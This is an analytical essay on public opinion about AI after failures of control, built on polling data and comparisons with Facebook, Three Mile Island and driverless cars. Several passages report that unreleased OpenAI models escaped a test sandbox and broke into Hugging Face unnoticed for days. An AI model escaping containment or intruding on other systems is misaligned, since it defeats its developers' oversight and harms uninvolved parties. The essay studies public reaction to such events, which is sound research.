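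A total of about 3,100 people across the four main groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1 SD effect of ability. The same sample could detect a 0.2 SD difference in the effect of motives between able and unable companies. Researchers should ask everyone again a month later. Hou and colleagues and Bingaman and colleagues measured only immediate reactions, and an opinion that fades within weeks is unlikely to affect how people vote or what they ask of politicians.

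## Do public failures of control raise the demand for regulation?

During 2026, Americans became more worried about AI and somewhat more supportive of regulating it, but polls can't show that public failures of control were the reason. The share who thought AI was advancing too fast was about the same in May as in late July, days after news broke that OpenAI's models had hacked another company. AI gained more ground as a political priority in September and October, when AI companies were calling for slower development and candidates were campaigning for the midterms.

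### Failures in public and failures in testing

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people publicly on the social network X. In July 2025, after xAI had instructed it to give less weight to political correctness, it posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts and apologised. Around the start of 2026, users got Grok to make sexualised images of real women without their consent, and in some cases of children. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature.

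Grok was a *deployed model*, meaning one in use by customers or the public, in both episodes, but the two episodes give people different reasons to doubt xAI. xAI presumably didn't want Grok to praise Hitler, so the 2025 episode was a failure of developer control. In 2026 Grok was mostly doing what its users asked, and xAI had chosen to allow more than most of its rivals did. That looks more like carelessness about harm than an inability to prevent it, so it gives people more reason to doubt xAI's motives than its competence.

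*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the models in a "sandbox", an environment with no internet connection, but they got out and reached the internet. No OpenAI employee had directed them to do this, and nobody at the company knew about it for several days.

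OpenAI lost control of these models through failures in how it contained and monitored a test, so the incident is only indirect evidence about whether a product such as ChatGPT will behave. Members of the public may not distinguish between a test and a product, and they have some reason not to, because the test damaged Hugging Face, which hadn't agreed to take part. An expert quoted in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) said that what happens inside the leading AI companies now clearly affects everyone outside them.

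The distinction matters for regulation. After the break-in, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to test all models above a certain capability level before release. A law that applied only at release would not have prevented the break-in, because the models escaped while OpenAI was still testing them. Preventing a repeat would take rules on how companies contain and monitor models during development. Pollsters usually ask about tests before release, so they could miss some of the demand for regulation that an incident like this creates.

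Someone who followed the story closely might even have wanted fewer rules on models that anyone can download and run. Hugging Face said it could detect the intrusion only with a Chinese model of this kind, because a closed commercial model had refused to help. Perrigo reports that many AI companies then urged the US government not to ban downloadable models. Safety advocates, however, feared that such models would soon be able to carry out similar attacks and could not be recalled.

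### Opinion before and after the break-in

Wording and answer options affect poll results, as Roser (2026) also warns in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, so only polls that ask the same question in the same way can show a change in opinion. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of respondents in a September Ipsos poll said AI was having a negative impact on society. In another Ipsos poll in October, 57% said AI was bad for society, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). Opinion is very unlikely to have moved 18 points in a month. Nearly everyone in the October poll chose "good" or "bad", while half of the September respondents said neither "positive" nor "negative".

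Two polls that YouGov ran for *The Economist* come closest to a before-and-after test of the break-in. YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI development on 9–11 May and again on 25–27 July, within about a week of the news.

| AI is advancing | May | July | July, leaving out people who chose none of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 71% | 63% | 71% |
| At about the right pace | 27% | 24% | 27% |
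| Too slowly | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| None of these | 0% | 11% | – |
| People | 1,549 | 1,559 | about 1,388 |

The 8-point fall in concern after the break-in may come from a difference in how the two polls were reported. The May answers add up to 100% and the July answers to only 89%, so YouGov probably treated undecided people differently. Dividing July's 63 by 0.89 gives 71%, the same as in May. This assumes that people who were unsure in July would have split like everyone else if made to choose.

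The sample sizes show how large a change these polls could have detected. Each poll's chance variation depends on its result and on the number of people in it. Adding the two together and multiplying by 1.96, the standard figure for 95% confidence, gives the margin of error for the change:

1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 1,549 + 0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 1,388) ≈ 3.3 points

Weighting widens the true margin of error because some people's answers count for more than others'. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), the spring survey of 1,330 people has a published margin of 3.5 points, compared with 2.7 if it had not been weighted. YouGov's published margins imply slightly more widening, which brings the 3.3-point margin to about 4.5 points.

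The polls therefore show no sign of a change, but they could easily have missed a rise of 3 or 4 points. Many people may not have heard the news yet. Only 29% of Americans didn't already think AI was advancing too fast. If a quarter of that group had heard the news and all of them had been persuaded, the share of Americans who think AI is advancing too fast would have risen by about 7 points. If half of them had been persuaded, the rise would have been less than 4 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in these polls.

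Views of AI's ethics didn't change noticeably either. In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, three-quarters of Americans thought AI incapable of making ethical decisions (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*). In late July, 73% did not trust it to make such decisions.

The Quinnipiac University Poll, which covers a longer period, found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. However, the question was about daily life, and a break-in at a company most people have never used is no reason to expect harm there. People could have become much less confident in OpenAI's control over its models without changing their answer.

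None of these questions was about regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey provides a better baseline for that, because it finished on 19 July, just before the break-in became public. In it, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. If the centre repeats the question, the comparison will show whether demand for regulation has risen, but not why.

### Had people heard of the incidents?

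No published poll appears to have asked Americans whether they knew about the Hugging Face break-in. The closest result is from the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 69% said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. This suggests that warnings about AI had reached most of the public, but some people may have heard them without hearing about the break-in.

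Fewer people may have heard about the Grok episodes than the press coverage suggests. In Morning Consult's tracking data for March and April 2026, collected after both episodes, 80% of Americans still had no opinion of xAI, though some of them may know Grok without knowing who makes it. Net trust in xAI fell over the year to April 2026, possibly in reaction to Grok's behaviour, but net trust in Meta AI, which had no part in either episode, fell nearly as much.

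### Larger changes in the autumn

The clearest rise in demand for regulation is in Navigator Research's polls, where the share of Americans who wanted more regulation of AI rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. That rise exceeds sampling error if each poll surveyed at least 500 people, or about 830 if weighting widened the margin of error as much as it did for Annenberg. National polls are usually at least that large, so the rise is probably real. But those ten months included Grok's image episode, the break-in and most of an election campaign.

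Navigator asked about political priorities more often, so its polls give a better idea of when opinion changed. The share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress was 7% in December, 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. It therefore rose much faster in the two months after August than in the eight months before. If the break-in had been the main cause, and news of it had spread quickly, the share would probably have risen more by August. The timing fits the warnings and campaigning of September and October better, although the break-in may have made those warnings more believable.

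The share of people who thought AI was an urgent issue tripled, while the share who wanted more regulation, already large, grew by a tenth. Failures of control might therefore affect how much people care about AI regulation more than whether they favour it. A poll that measured only support for regulation would miss most of that effect.

Reuters reports that the share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Ipsos first asked in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If August's margin was the same, the margin for the change was about 4 points, so the rise could be due to chance. In the September poll, 73% said AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, while 13% thought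 it would be bad. Without earlier answers to those questions, we can't tell how much the summer's events contributed to these views.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also reports rising concern. In its poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. YouGov surveyed 1,401 registered voters from 18 to 21 September, whereas its May and July polls covered all adult citizens. Registered voters tend to be older and to follow politics more closely, so the change of sample could explain part of any difference from the earlier polls.

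In YouGov's longest comparison, between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44% (*Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). Even if each poll included only 300 liberals, the margin of error for their change would be about 10 points after weighting, so a 19-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

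### What else happened in the same months

The break-in was one of several events in 2026 that could have made people more worried about AI or keener to regulate it.

| When | Events | Opinion in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | New York pauses the construction of data centres | |
| Late July | The Hugging Face break-in becomes public | 71% of people with an opinion say AI is advancing too fast, as in May |
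| August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training | 11% put AI among their top five priorities |
| September | AI companies call for slower development; a researcher leaves Anthropic over the danger to humanity; OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | 16% put AI among their top five priorities |
| October | The midterm campaign nears its end | 21% put AI among their top five priorities; 66% want more regulation |

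Fear for jobs was growing before the break-in. In a Pew Research Center survey from 22–28 June, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% two years earlier (TechSpot, *Pew survey*). The same survey found that young adults were becoming more concerned about AI (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

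The dispute over data centres was too. On 14 July, New York became the first state to enforce a pause on building them, according to a WIRED post quoted in *How Public Opinion Is Turning Against AI* (2026), a discussion on the website Drudge Retort. By October, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new ones in the country. The midterm campaign then gave candidates a reason to talk about data centres and AI, so people would have heard more about both even if no model had escaped.

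Opinion of AI was also worsening before these incidents. In June 2025, the month before Grok praised Hitler, a YouGov survey found that Americans were increasingly likely to say AI had a negative effect on society. Quinnipiac reported in March 2026 that growing numbers of people thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives and in education. If a poll finds more concern after an incident than before it, the increase may just be part of this trend.

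YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in September after a week of warnings about the technology's dangers, found that worry was also growing in Britain, which has no midterm elections. The American campaign is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the growing worry. But Britons heard about the break-in and the warnings at about the same time as Americans did, so comparing the two countries can't separate the effects of the break-in from those of the warnings.

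### Why timing can't establish the cause

The effects of the break-in and the later warnings are hard to separate even in principle, because the break-in may have led to the warnings. If company leaders called for a slowdown partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face, and their calls worried the public, the break-in was an indirect cause of that worry. If the leaders would have spoken out anyway, their warnings were a separate cause.

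Asking people whether they had heard of the break-in would help less than one might expect, because people who follow AI news probably differ from people who don't. In a late-2024 survey reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. If people who had heard of the break-in were more worried than others in August, they might already have been more worried in June.

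A stronger method is to use a survey that is already under way when the news breaks. People who answer the day before should be similar to those who answer the day after, and little else will have changed in between. Annenberg's summer survey ran for nearly five weeks but ended just too early for this. Pollsters can't time a survey to an incident, but one that interviews people every day, as Morning Consult does for its brand ratings, could prepare for the next incident by adding a question on whether AI companies can control their models.

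It would also help to include questions that the incident shouldn't affect. A break-in by a rogue model gives people a reason to doubt developers' control, but little reason to expect fewer jobs for accountants. If confidence in control dropped sharply in the days after the news while fears about jobs stayed the same, the incident would be the most likely cause. If both changed by about the same amount, a general turn against AI would be a more plausible explanation.

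### Do warning shots have a lasting effect?

Some AI safety advocates expect a "warning shot", an alarming but not catastrophic accident, to change opinion in a way that arguments haven't. Perrigo describes the break-in as the kind they had long worried about. In a discussion published by The Argument, an American magazine, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it might take a crisis to make AI matter more to the public. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's head of political data, compared AI with abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular beforehand, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened.

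The comparison supports the idea that people react more strongly to an event than to a description of one. However, the end of *Roe* changed the law for millions of women, whereas the Hugging Face break-in had no direct effect on most Americans. If the size of the reaction depends on how many people an event directly affects, the break-in is a poor test of what a larger failure would do. But in Slovic and colleagues' small study of accidents, people's reactions depended on whether an accident revealed a new danger, not on how many people it killed. By that standard, the break-in should have caused considerable alarm, so the lack of any visible change in late July counts slightly against the idea.

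Concern about AI has faded before. In April 2023, days after an open letter from Musk and others called for a six-month pause in AI development, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. That November, YouGov found 43% among 1,989 people, and a survey reported by MarketingProfs found 36% among 1,110 people a year later. The last drop, of 7 points, is larger than the margin of error for the change, about 4.6 points after weighting. Different survey panels could explain some of that drop, since the AIMS supplement got 52% with the same wording in mid-2023. Gallup found a similar dip, with 40% saying AI does more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

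The alarm of 2023 came from warnings about future systems, and it may have faded because nothing terrible followed. In 2026 there were also real incidents, which could make the concern last longer, particularly if more occur. So far, though, the polls cover only the first few months.

Another view is that incidents mostly harden the opinions people already hold. The gap between liberals and conservatives on human extinction partly supports this, because over the same three years of news liberals became far more worried while conservatives' concern stayed about the same. But the two groups were almost equally concerned in 2023, so liberals weren't simply becoming surer of an old opinion, and conservatives didn't react against the warnings. More likely, AI became a partisan subject as technology leaders grew closer to a Republican president, and liberals became readier than conservatives to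 believe bad news about those leaders' companies.

Despite this divide, most Republicans wanted more regulation in Navigator's October poll. Someone can dismiss the idea that AI will end humanity and still want rules because a company's models broke into another company's computers, or because they worry about jobs or electricity bills.

Polls in 2027 should help show whether the changes of 2026 last. If the midterm campaign was the main cause, AI should fall back down the list of political priorities now that the campaign is over. If AI keeps its place without a new incident or new warnings, the campaign will be a less convincing explanation, though fear of job losses could still be keeping it there.

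## What happened when people lost trust in other technology companies?

Lost trust doesn't always lead to a lasting demand for regulation, though pollsters have rarely measured the two together. Facebook lost much of the public's trust after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, yet Americans were no more in favor of regulating technology companies in 2024 than they had been soon after the scandal. Support for nuclear power dropped after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and partly recovered within nine months. Fear of driverless cars rose after a fatal crash in 2018 and has gone up and down since.

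### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, news organisations revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. The data came from a personality quiz on Facebook, which at the time let apps collect information about users' friends. Facebook had found out in 2015 but hadn't told the people affected.

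People had more reason to doubt Facebook's motives than its competence, because its software had worked as intended and sharing data with outside apps had helped the company grow. *Survey finds public trust in Facebook plummeted after Cambridge Analytical scandal* (2018) describes a poll by the Ponemon Institute, a research group, in which 27% of Americans thought Facebook was committed to protecting their privacy, 52 points fewer than in 2017. The true drop may have been smaller. Ponemon's figures imply that 79% believed this in 2017, but another pollster found that only 61% had a favourable opinion of Facebook in October 2017.

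That other pollster was SurveyMonkey, working for the news site Axios. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2018) reports that favourable opinions had fallen to 48% by 21–23 March, days after the news. Facebook's net favourability fell by 28 points over those five months, compared with 13 for Amazon, 12 for Google, 10 for Apple and 7 for Twitter. If Facebook would otherwise have lost as much as those four did on average, the scandal cost it about:

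28 − (13 + 12 + 10 + 7) ÷ 4 = 17.5 points

This estimate is rough, because Facebook had other troubles that winter and the scandal may have hurt its rivals too. The damage lasted at least a year. Axios' *Facebook's reputation is sinking fast* (2019) reports that the company's reputation reached a new low in a Harris Poll ranking, with especially poor scores for ethics, citizenship and trust.

Demand for regulation also rose, but before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In November 2017, about 40% of Americans worried that the government wouldn't do enough to regulate technology companies. By February 2018 the share was 55%, a rise that Axios' *Public wants Big Tech regulated* (2018) linked to Russian meddling in the 2016 election, fake news and addictive products. The share then stayed about the same while Facebook's popularity collapsed. It was 53% just after the Cambridge Analytica news,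 according to Axios' *Public still mixed on regulating Big Tech* (2018), and 55% that November, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2018).

The question is an imperfect measure, though, because people's answers depend partly on what they expect the government to do. Axios suggested that the 2-point dip in March came from people who now expected more regulation and feared it might go too far, but a dip that small could also be due to chance.

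A few months later, Pew Research Center (2018) found that 75% of Americans thought major technology companies didn't do enough to protect users' data. Also in 2018, 65% said the companies often failed to anticipate how their products would affect society, which is closer to doubting their competence. Even so, 69% thought the companies were about as ethical as others, and 22% thought them less ethical.

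### Trust kept falling, but demand for regulation didn't keep rising

Pew has repeatedly asked Americans whether the government should regulate major technology companies more than it does now. The share saying "more" was 51% in mid-2018 and 47% in June 2020, according to *56% of Americans Support More Regulation of Technology Companies*, an article from the New Jersey business association NJBIA. It rose to 56% in April 2021 and fell to 44% a year later. By February 2024 it was back at 51%, according to Pew's *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* (2024).

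Trust in large technology companies has fallen in the US and worldwide. Brookings' *How Americans' confidence in technology firms has dropped* describes a survey that interviewed many of the same people in mid-2018 and again in 2021. Average confidence fell in every institution, but it fell most for Facebook, Amazon and Google, by 13% to 18%. Among the institutions included in both surveys, Facebook went from third-least trusted to least trusted. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that 32% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies in 2020, compared with 20% in June 2026. The share with very little or none rose from 32% to 41% in the last year. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports a worldwide fall of 3 points in a year.

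Demand for regulation of technology companies fell by 12 points in the year after 2021 even though trust kept falling, which suggests that distrust was not the main cause of demand. Most of the drop was probably partisan. Pew Research Center's *Support for more regulation of tech companies has declined in U.S.* reports that the share of conservative Republicans who wanted more regulation fell from 59% to 35%. Gallup's *Confidence in Big Business, Big Tech Wanes Among Republicans* had recorded an 18-point fall in Republicans' confidence in large technology companies between 2020 and 2021, when many Republicans accused the companies of censoring conservatives. Pew's 2022 survey began the day Twitter accepted Elon Musk's takeover offer, which may have made some conservatives less keen on regulation.

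Axios' *Regulation nation* (2022) reports that support for stricter regulation of large technology companies grew between 2018 and 2022, from 23% to 31% among Republicans and from 27% to 39% among Democrats. These levels are well below Pew's, so the two surveys probably asked quite different questions.

The US government's response was limited. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, fined Facebook $5 billion over its handling of privacy. California passed a privacy law in June 2018, but by 2024 Congress had not passed a general one. Pew asked about more regulation "than now", so new rules could have satisfied some people and kept the figure from rising, but there were so few new federal rules that this is unlikely to be the main reason it didn't rise.

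### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a stuck valve and operator mistakes caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident released little radiation, but the company clearly lost control of its reactor for a time. This makes the accident a closer parallel to an AI model going rogue than the Facebook scandal was.

*Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a 1980 article in the magazine *Resources*, reviewed more than 40 polls. In Harris polls before the accident, supporters of building more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points. Their lead shrank to 1 point just after the accident and recovered to 19 by August. Opponents briefly took the lead in the autumn, around the time a presidential commission published its report on the accident. By January 1980, nine months after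 the accident, supporters were ahead by 12 points, about half their original lead.

Americans' beliefs about the safety of nuclear plants hardly changed after the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1978, 64% called the plants very or somewhat safe, and 67% did in the week after the accident. Resources suggests that some people found the accident reassuring because nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked, while others thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe. Many people had also turned against nuclear power before the accident. In late 1978, 56% opposed a plant in their own community, and that figure barely moved afterward. Opinion of technology companies had likewise shifted before Cambridge Analytica, and opinion of AI was worsening before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

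Most people wanted conditions on nuclear power rather than an end to it. Between 67% and 75% supported a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered, but no more than 26% opposed new licences if the government insisted on better safety standards. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* reports that 23% wanted all plants closed and 60% did not. Support for AI bans similarly depends on the alternatives.

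The accident also damaged trust in Metropolitan Edison's motives. Its spokesmen played down the danger and later had to correct themselves. In several polls, most people accused the company of hiding the danger from the public. Someone who called for stricter rules in April 1979 could have been reacting to the meltdown, the company's reassurances or both.

Stricter regulation followed, and it outlasted the public's alarm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which already licensed every US reactor, stopped issuing operating licences for a time, reorganised itself and tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. The industry set up its own inspection body. Because the regulator already had the power to act, none of these changes required the public to stay frightened for years.

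Opinion later changed in response to events other than the accident. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* reports that support fell from 55% in 1989 to 45% in 1999, although there was no major American accident in that time. In 1999, 60% thought plants had become safer, but half still expected a serious accident, the same share as in 1989. *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy*, by Bisconti Research, a pollster with close ties to the nuclear industry, reports that support has more recently reached a record high.

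Reactions abroad varied too. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports that 97% of the French and 82% of the Japanese had heard of the accident, but that its effect on support for nuclear power differed considerably between countries. Even when almost everyone hears about a failure, its effect on opinion depends on other things, such as how much people think they need the technology.

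### Driverless cars

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. The share who would be too afraid fell from 78% to 63% during 2017, according to Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018). It rose to 73% a few months later, after the Uber crash and other accidents, according to AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018).

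Fear was still above 70% the following year, according to Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). By 2022 it was down to 55%, lower than before the crash, but CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* reports a jump to 68% in 2023. It then fell to 66% in 2024 and 61% in 2025 (F&I and Showroom, *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech*, 2025). The 2018 crash seems to have delayed acceptance by a few years at most, although we can't know how quickly fear would have fallen without it.

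At first, a death caused by Uber's failing product did less visible damage to its reputation than misuse of data did to Facebook's. In the SurveyMonkey poll taken three to five days after the crash, Uber's net favourability was slightly higher than in October, while Facebook's had collapsed. Uber's recovery from a series of scandals in 2017 may have masked some of the damage, and some people may not have heard about the crash.

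AAA asked about fear rather than regulation. A driver who is afraid of driverless cars can refuse to ride in one, but pedestrians still have to share the streets with them, so even people who never plan to use one have a reason to want rules. People who support the technology can want rules too. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

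After the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state. A bill to set national rules failed in Congress that year. In 2021 the federal road safety regulator, which could already order recalls of unsafe cars, began requiring companies to report crashes, a measure closer to disclosure than to a ban.

### Why companies recover from some failures more easily

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) offers a reason why Facebook's reputation might suffer more than Uber's. When people judge ability, they treat one good performance as proof, because an incompetent person couldn't have managed it, and excuse one bad performance, because anybody can have an off day. When they judge integrity, they give more weight to bad behavior. They consider someone a thief after one theft, but one honest act proves little to them, since a dishonest person may behave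 well when watched.

From this, Kim and colleagues predicted that an apology would work better after a failure of competence and a denial after a failure of integrity. An apology admits guilt but promises improvement. After a failure of competence, the promise is believable and the admission isn't very damaging, but after a failure of integrity, the admission is severely damaging and the promise is hard to believe.

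They tested this on 200 students, who watched a video of a woman applying for a job as a tax accountant. Her former colleagues had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. Half of the students heard that she hadn't known the rules, and half that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics. As predicted, an apology generally worked better for the mistake and a denial for the deliberate act. This pattern held for how honest students thought she was, whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her, but not for how competent they thought she was.

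In a smaller pilot study with 71 students, accusing the applicant of either incompetence or dishonesty lowered students' ratings of both her competence and her integrity before she had replied. Kim and colleagues think this may be because they stopped the video at the accusation, leaving students unsure what else might emerge. The public is often similarly unsure just after an accident, so a model that escapes its developer's control could make people doubt the developer's motives even if the developer had been completely honest.

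Later research complicates the advice on denial. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues found that denial backfired if evidence of guilt emerged later. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found that refusing to comment is a poor response to failures of either competence or integrity. Results for organisations conflict. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people, found that an apology repaired trust better than an excuse or a refusal to take responsibility because people found it more credible, though it also had a drawback. Fuoli et al., however, found that denial worked better than apology for a company. A 2025 review of earlier research by Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi concludes that failures of integrity damage trust in organisations more than failures of competence do, and that apologies do less to repair the damage.

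This research seems to suggest that an AI company that loses control of a model could regain trust by admitting it and fixing the problem. But people may judge control differently from other kinds of competence. They judge a sprinter by her best race, whereas they may judge a company's control over its models as they judge a prison's security, by whether anything has ever escaped. If being in control means that a model never gets away, then one failure disproves it, and many successful tests prove little. Belief in a developer's control could therefore be as fragile as belief in its honesty.

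### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is easier to destroy than to create, and called this the *asymmetry principle*. Bad events, such as an accident or a lie, are definite and easy to notice, while a year of safe reactor operation attracts little attention. People also give bad news more weight and find its sources more credible. Once they distrust an organisation, they may avoid it or see whatever it does as further evidence against it.

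Slovic supported this with a study in which 103 students rated how 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news had much larger effects than good news. In the item that raised trust most, a board of local citizens and environmentalists gained the legal power to shut the plant down. This suggests that an AI company might gain more trust by giving outsiders the power to stop its models than by reporting good results from its own tests.

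Later studies found the same asymmetry but questioned its cause. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about GM food, and bad news again affected trust more than good news did. They also examined whether existing opinions could explain this, since someone who already dislikes a technology is more likely to believe bad news about it. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found in two surveys that reactions depended both on whether the news was good or bad and on how much people already trusted the nuclear or food industry. Someone who already trusts a company may therefore keep trusting it after a failure.

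The real cases fit the principle only partly. Nuclear power lost 25 points of its lead within weeks and had regained 11 by the following January. Fear of driverless cars fell below its earlier level within four years, so a loss of trust needn't be permanent. Trust in large technology companies has been the slowest to recover, as one would expect if distrust of motives lasts longer. But three cases measured in different ways can't establish that it does, and Americans have lost confidence in most institutions over the same years.

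### How far the comparison with AI goes

The three technologies each resemble AI in some respects:

| | Facebook | Nuclear power | Driverless cars | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the product act on its own? | Partly, in choosing what people see | No | Yes, but only to drive | Yes, on many kinds of task |
| Do ordinary people use it? | Very widely | Only its electricity | Rarely | Widely |
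| Did a US regulator already have power over its safety? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| What did companies tell the public about danger? | Little | They played it down | They promised safer roads | Some warn of catastrophe |

The recoveries after Three Mile Island and the Uber crash may be a poor guide to how people would react to a serious failure of control over AI. A nuclear reactor can melt down, but it can't try to escape human control. Driverless cars are closer to AI because they can make decisions their developers never wanted, but people know what a car is supposed to do, and a crash affects only a small area. People have less idea what an AI agent might do next, and a small study of accidents by Slovic and colleagues suggests that such unfamiliar dangers cause more alarm.

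Daily use could make people more forgiving. In *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) reports that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of people who hadn't. Those who tried one were probably less nervous already, but the ride may have reassured them too. About half of American adults use chatbots, so many more people have had a chance to be reassured about those. But YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that in 2026 more Americans were willing to consider using Waymo, a driverless taxi service, even as their impression of it worsened.

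The lack of an established regulator may matter most after a failure. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft in March 2019, three days after the second crash. The FAA could act without waiting for public opinion to change. Congress passed a law on aircraft certification the next year. No US agency has similar power to withdraw an AI model, so strict rules would first require a new law, and public demand might have to last long enough to get one passed.

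AI companies also differ from Metropolitan Edison and Facebook in warning about their own products. A company that has admitted the danger is less likely to look dishonest when something goes wrong. But it may look reckless for building the product anyway, which could damage trust in its priorities. Warnings could also weaken the link between distrust and demand for regulation. If someone trusts Anthropic's judgement and hears its chief executive call for compulsory testing, that trust is a reason to want regulation.

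## Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI, but most also doubt that it will do a good job. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Fewer people, 59%, had similar doubts about US companies developing and using AI responsibly. But when pollsters make people choose between the government and companies, at least twice as many choose the government. When pollsters also offer independent experts as an option, more people usually choose them than either of the other two.

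The share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government and the share with little or no confidence in the companies add up to 126%, so at least 26% doubted both.

### How the options shape the answer

Verasight ran its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) during a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model. Of the respondents, 30% trusted the government more to determine whether the model was safe, and 14% trusted Anthropic more. The other 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

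Verasight also asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Forty-nine percent chose the government, 15% chose the companies, and 35% weren't sure. So at least 19% of adults (49 minus 30) wanted the government to have the final say in general but didn't say they trusted it more than Anthropic in this case.

Few people chose the answer in favour of companies, which gave the reason that companies "understand the technology better than regulators". The rest may agree that companies have more expertise but still object to a company judging its own product.

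Other pollsters have offered respondents different lists. In a December 2025 *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025), voters were divided over who should oversee AI, with no answer above 28%. Navigator Research had people pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Anthropic and the US AI policy organisation Fathom (2025) each measured trust in several institutions. The table compares these results with those from Verasight's question about the disputed model and from a choice the AI Policy Institute gave voters in June 2026. A dash means the published results include no such option.

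| Poll | What people answered | Government | Companies | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Whom they trust more to judge one model's safety | 30% | 14% | – |
| AI Policy Institute | Whether government or companies should lead on safety standards | 62% | 24% | – |
| Balara | Who should oversee AI | 26% states, 24% Congress, 11% president | 28% | – |
| Navigator Research | The three they most trust to regulate AI | 33% (a new federal agency) | 21% | 48% |
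| Anthropic | Whom they trust to make decisions about AI | 20% (federal) | 15% | 43% |
| Fathom | Whom they trust to govern AI | 35% (federal) | 50% | 56% |

In the Fox News poll, 61% of voters chose the states, Congress or the president, almost the same as the AI Policy Institute's 62%. The industry came first only because supporters of government oversight had to split their answers among those three options.

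Fathom's poll is the only one in which people trusted companies more than the government. Its figures add up to well over 100%, so respondents could say they trusted several institutions. Fathom also asked about "tech companies", which include firms that make popular phones and apps. Someone could trust Apple more than Congress in general and still want Congress, not OpenAI, to decide whether OpenAI's next model is safe.

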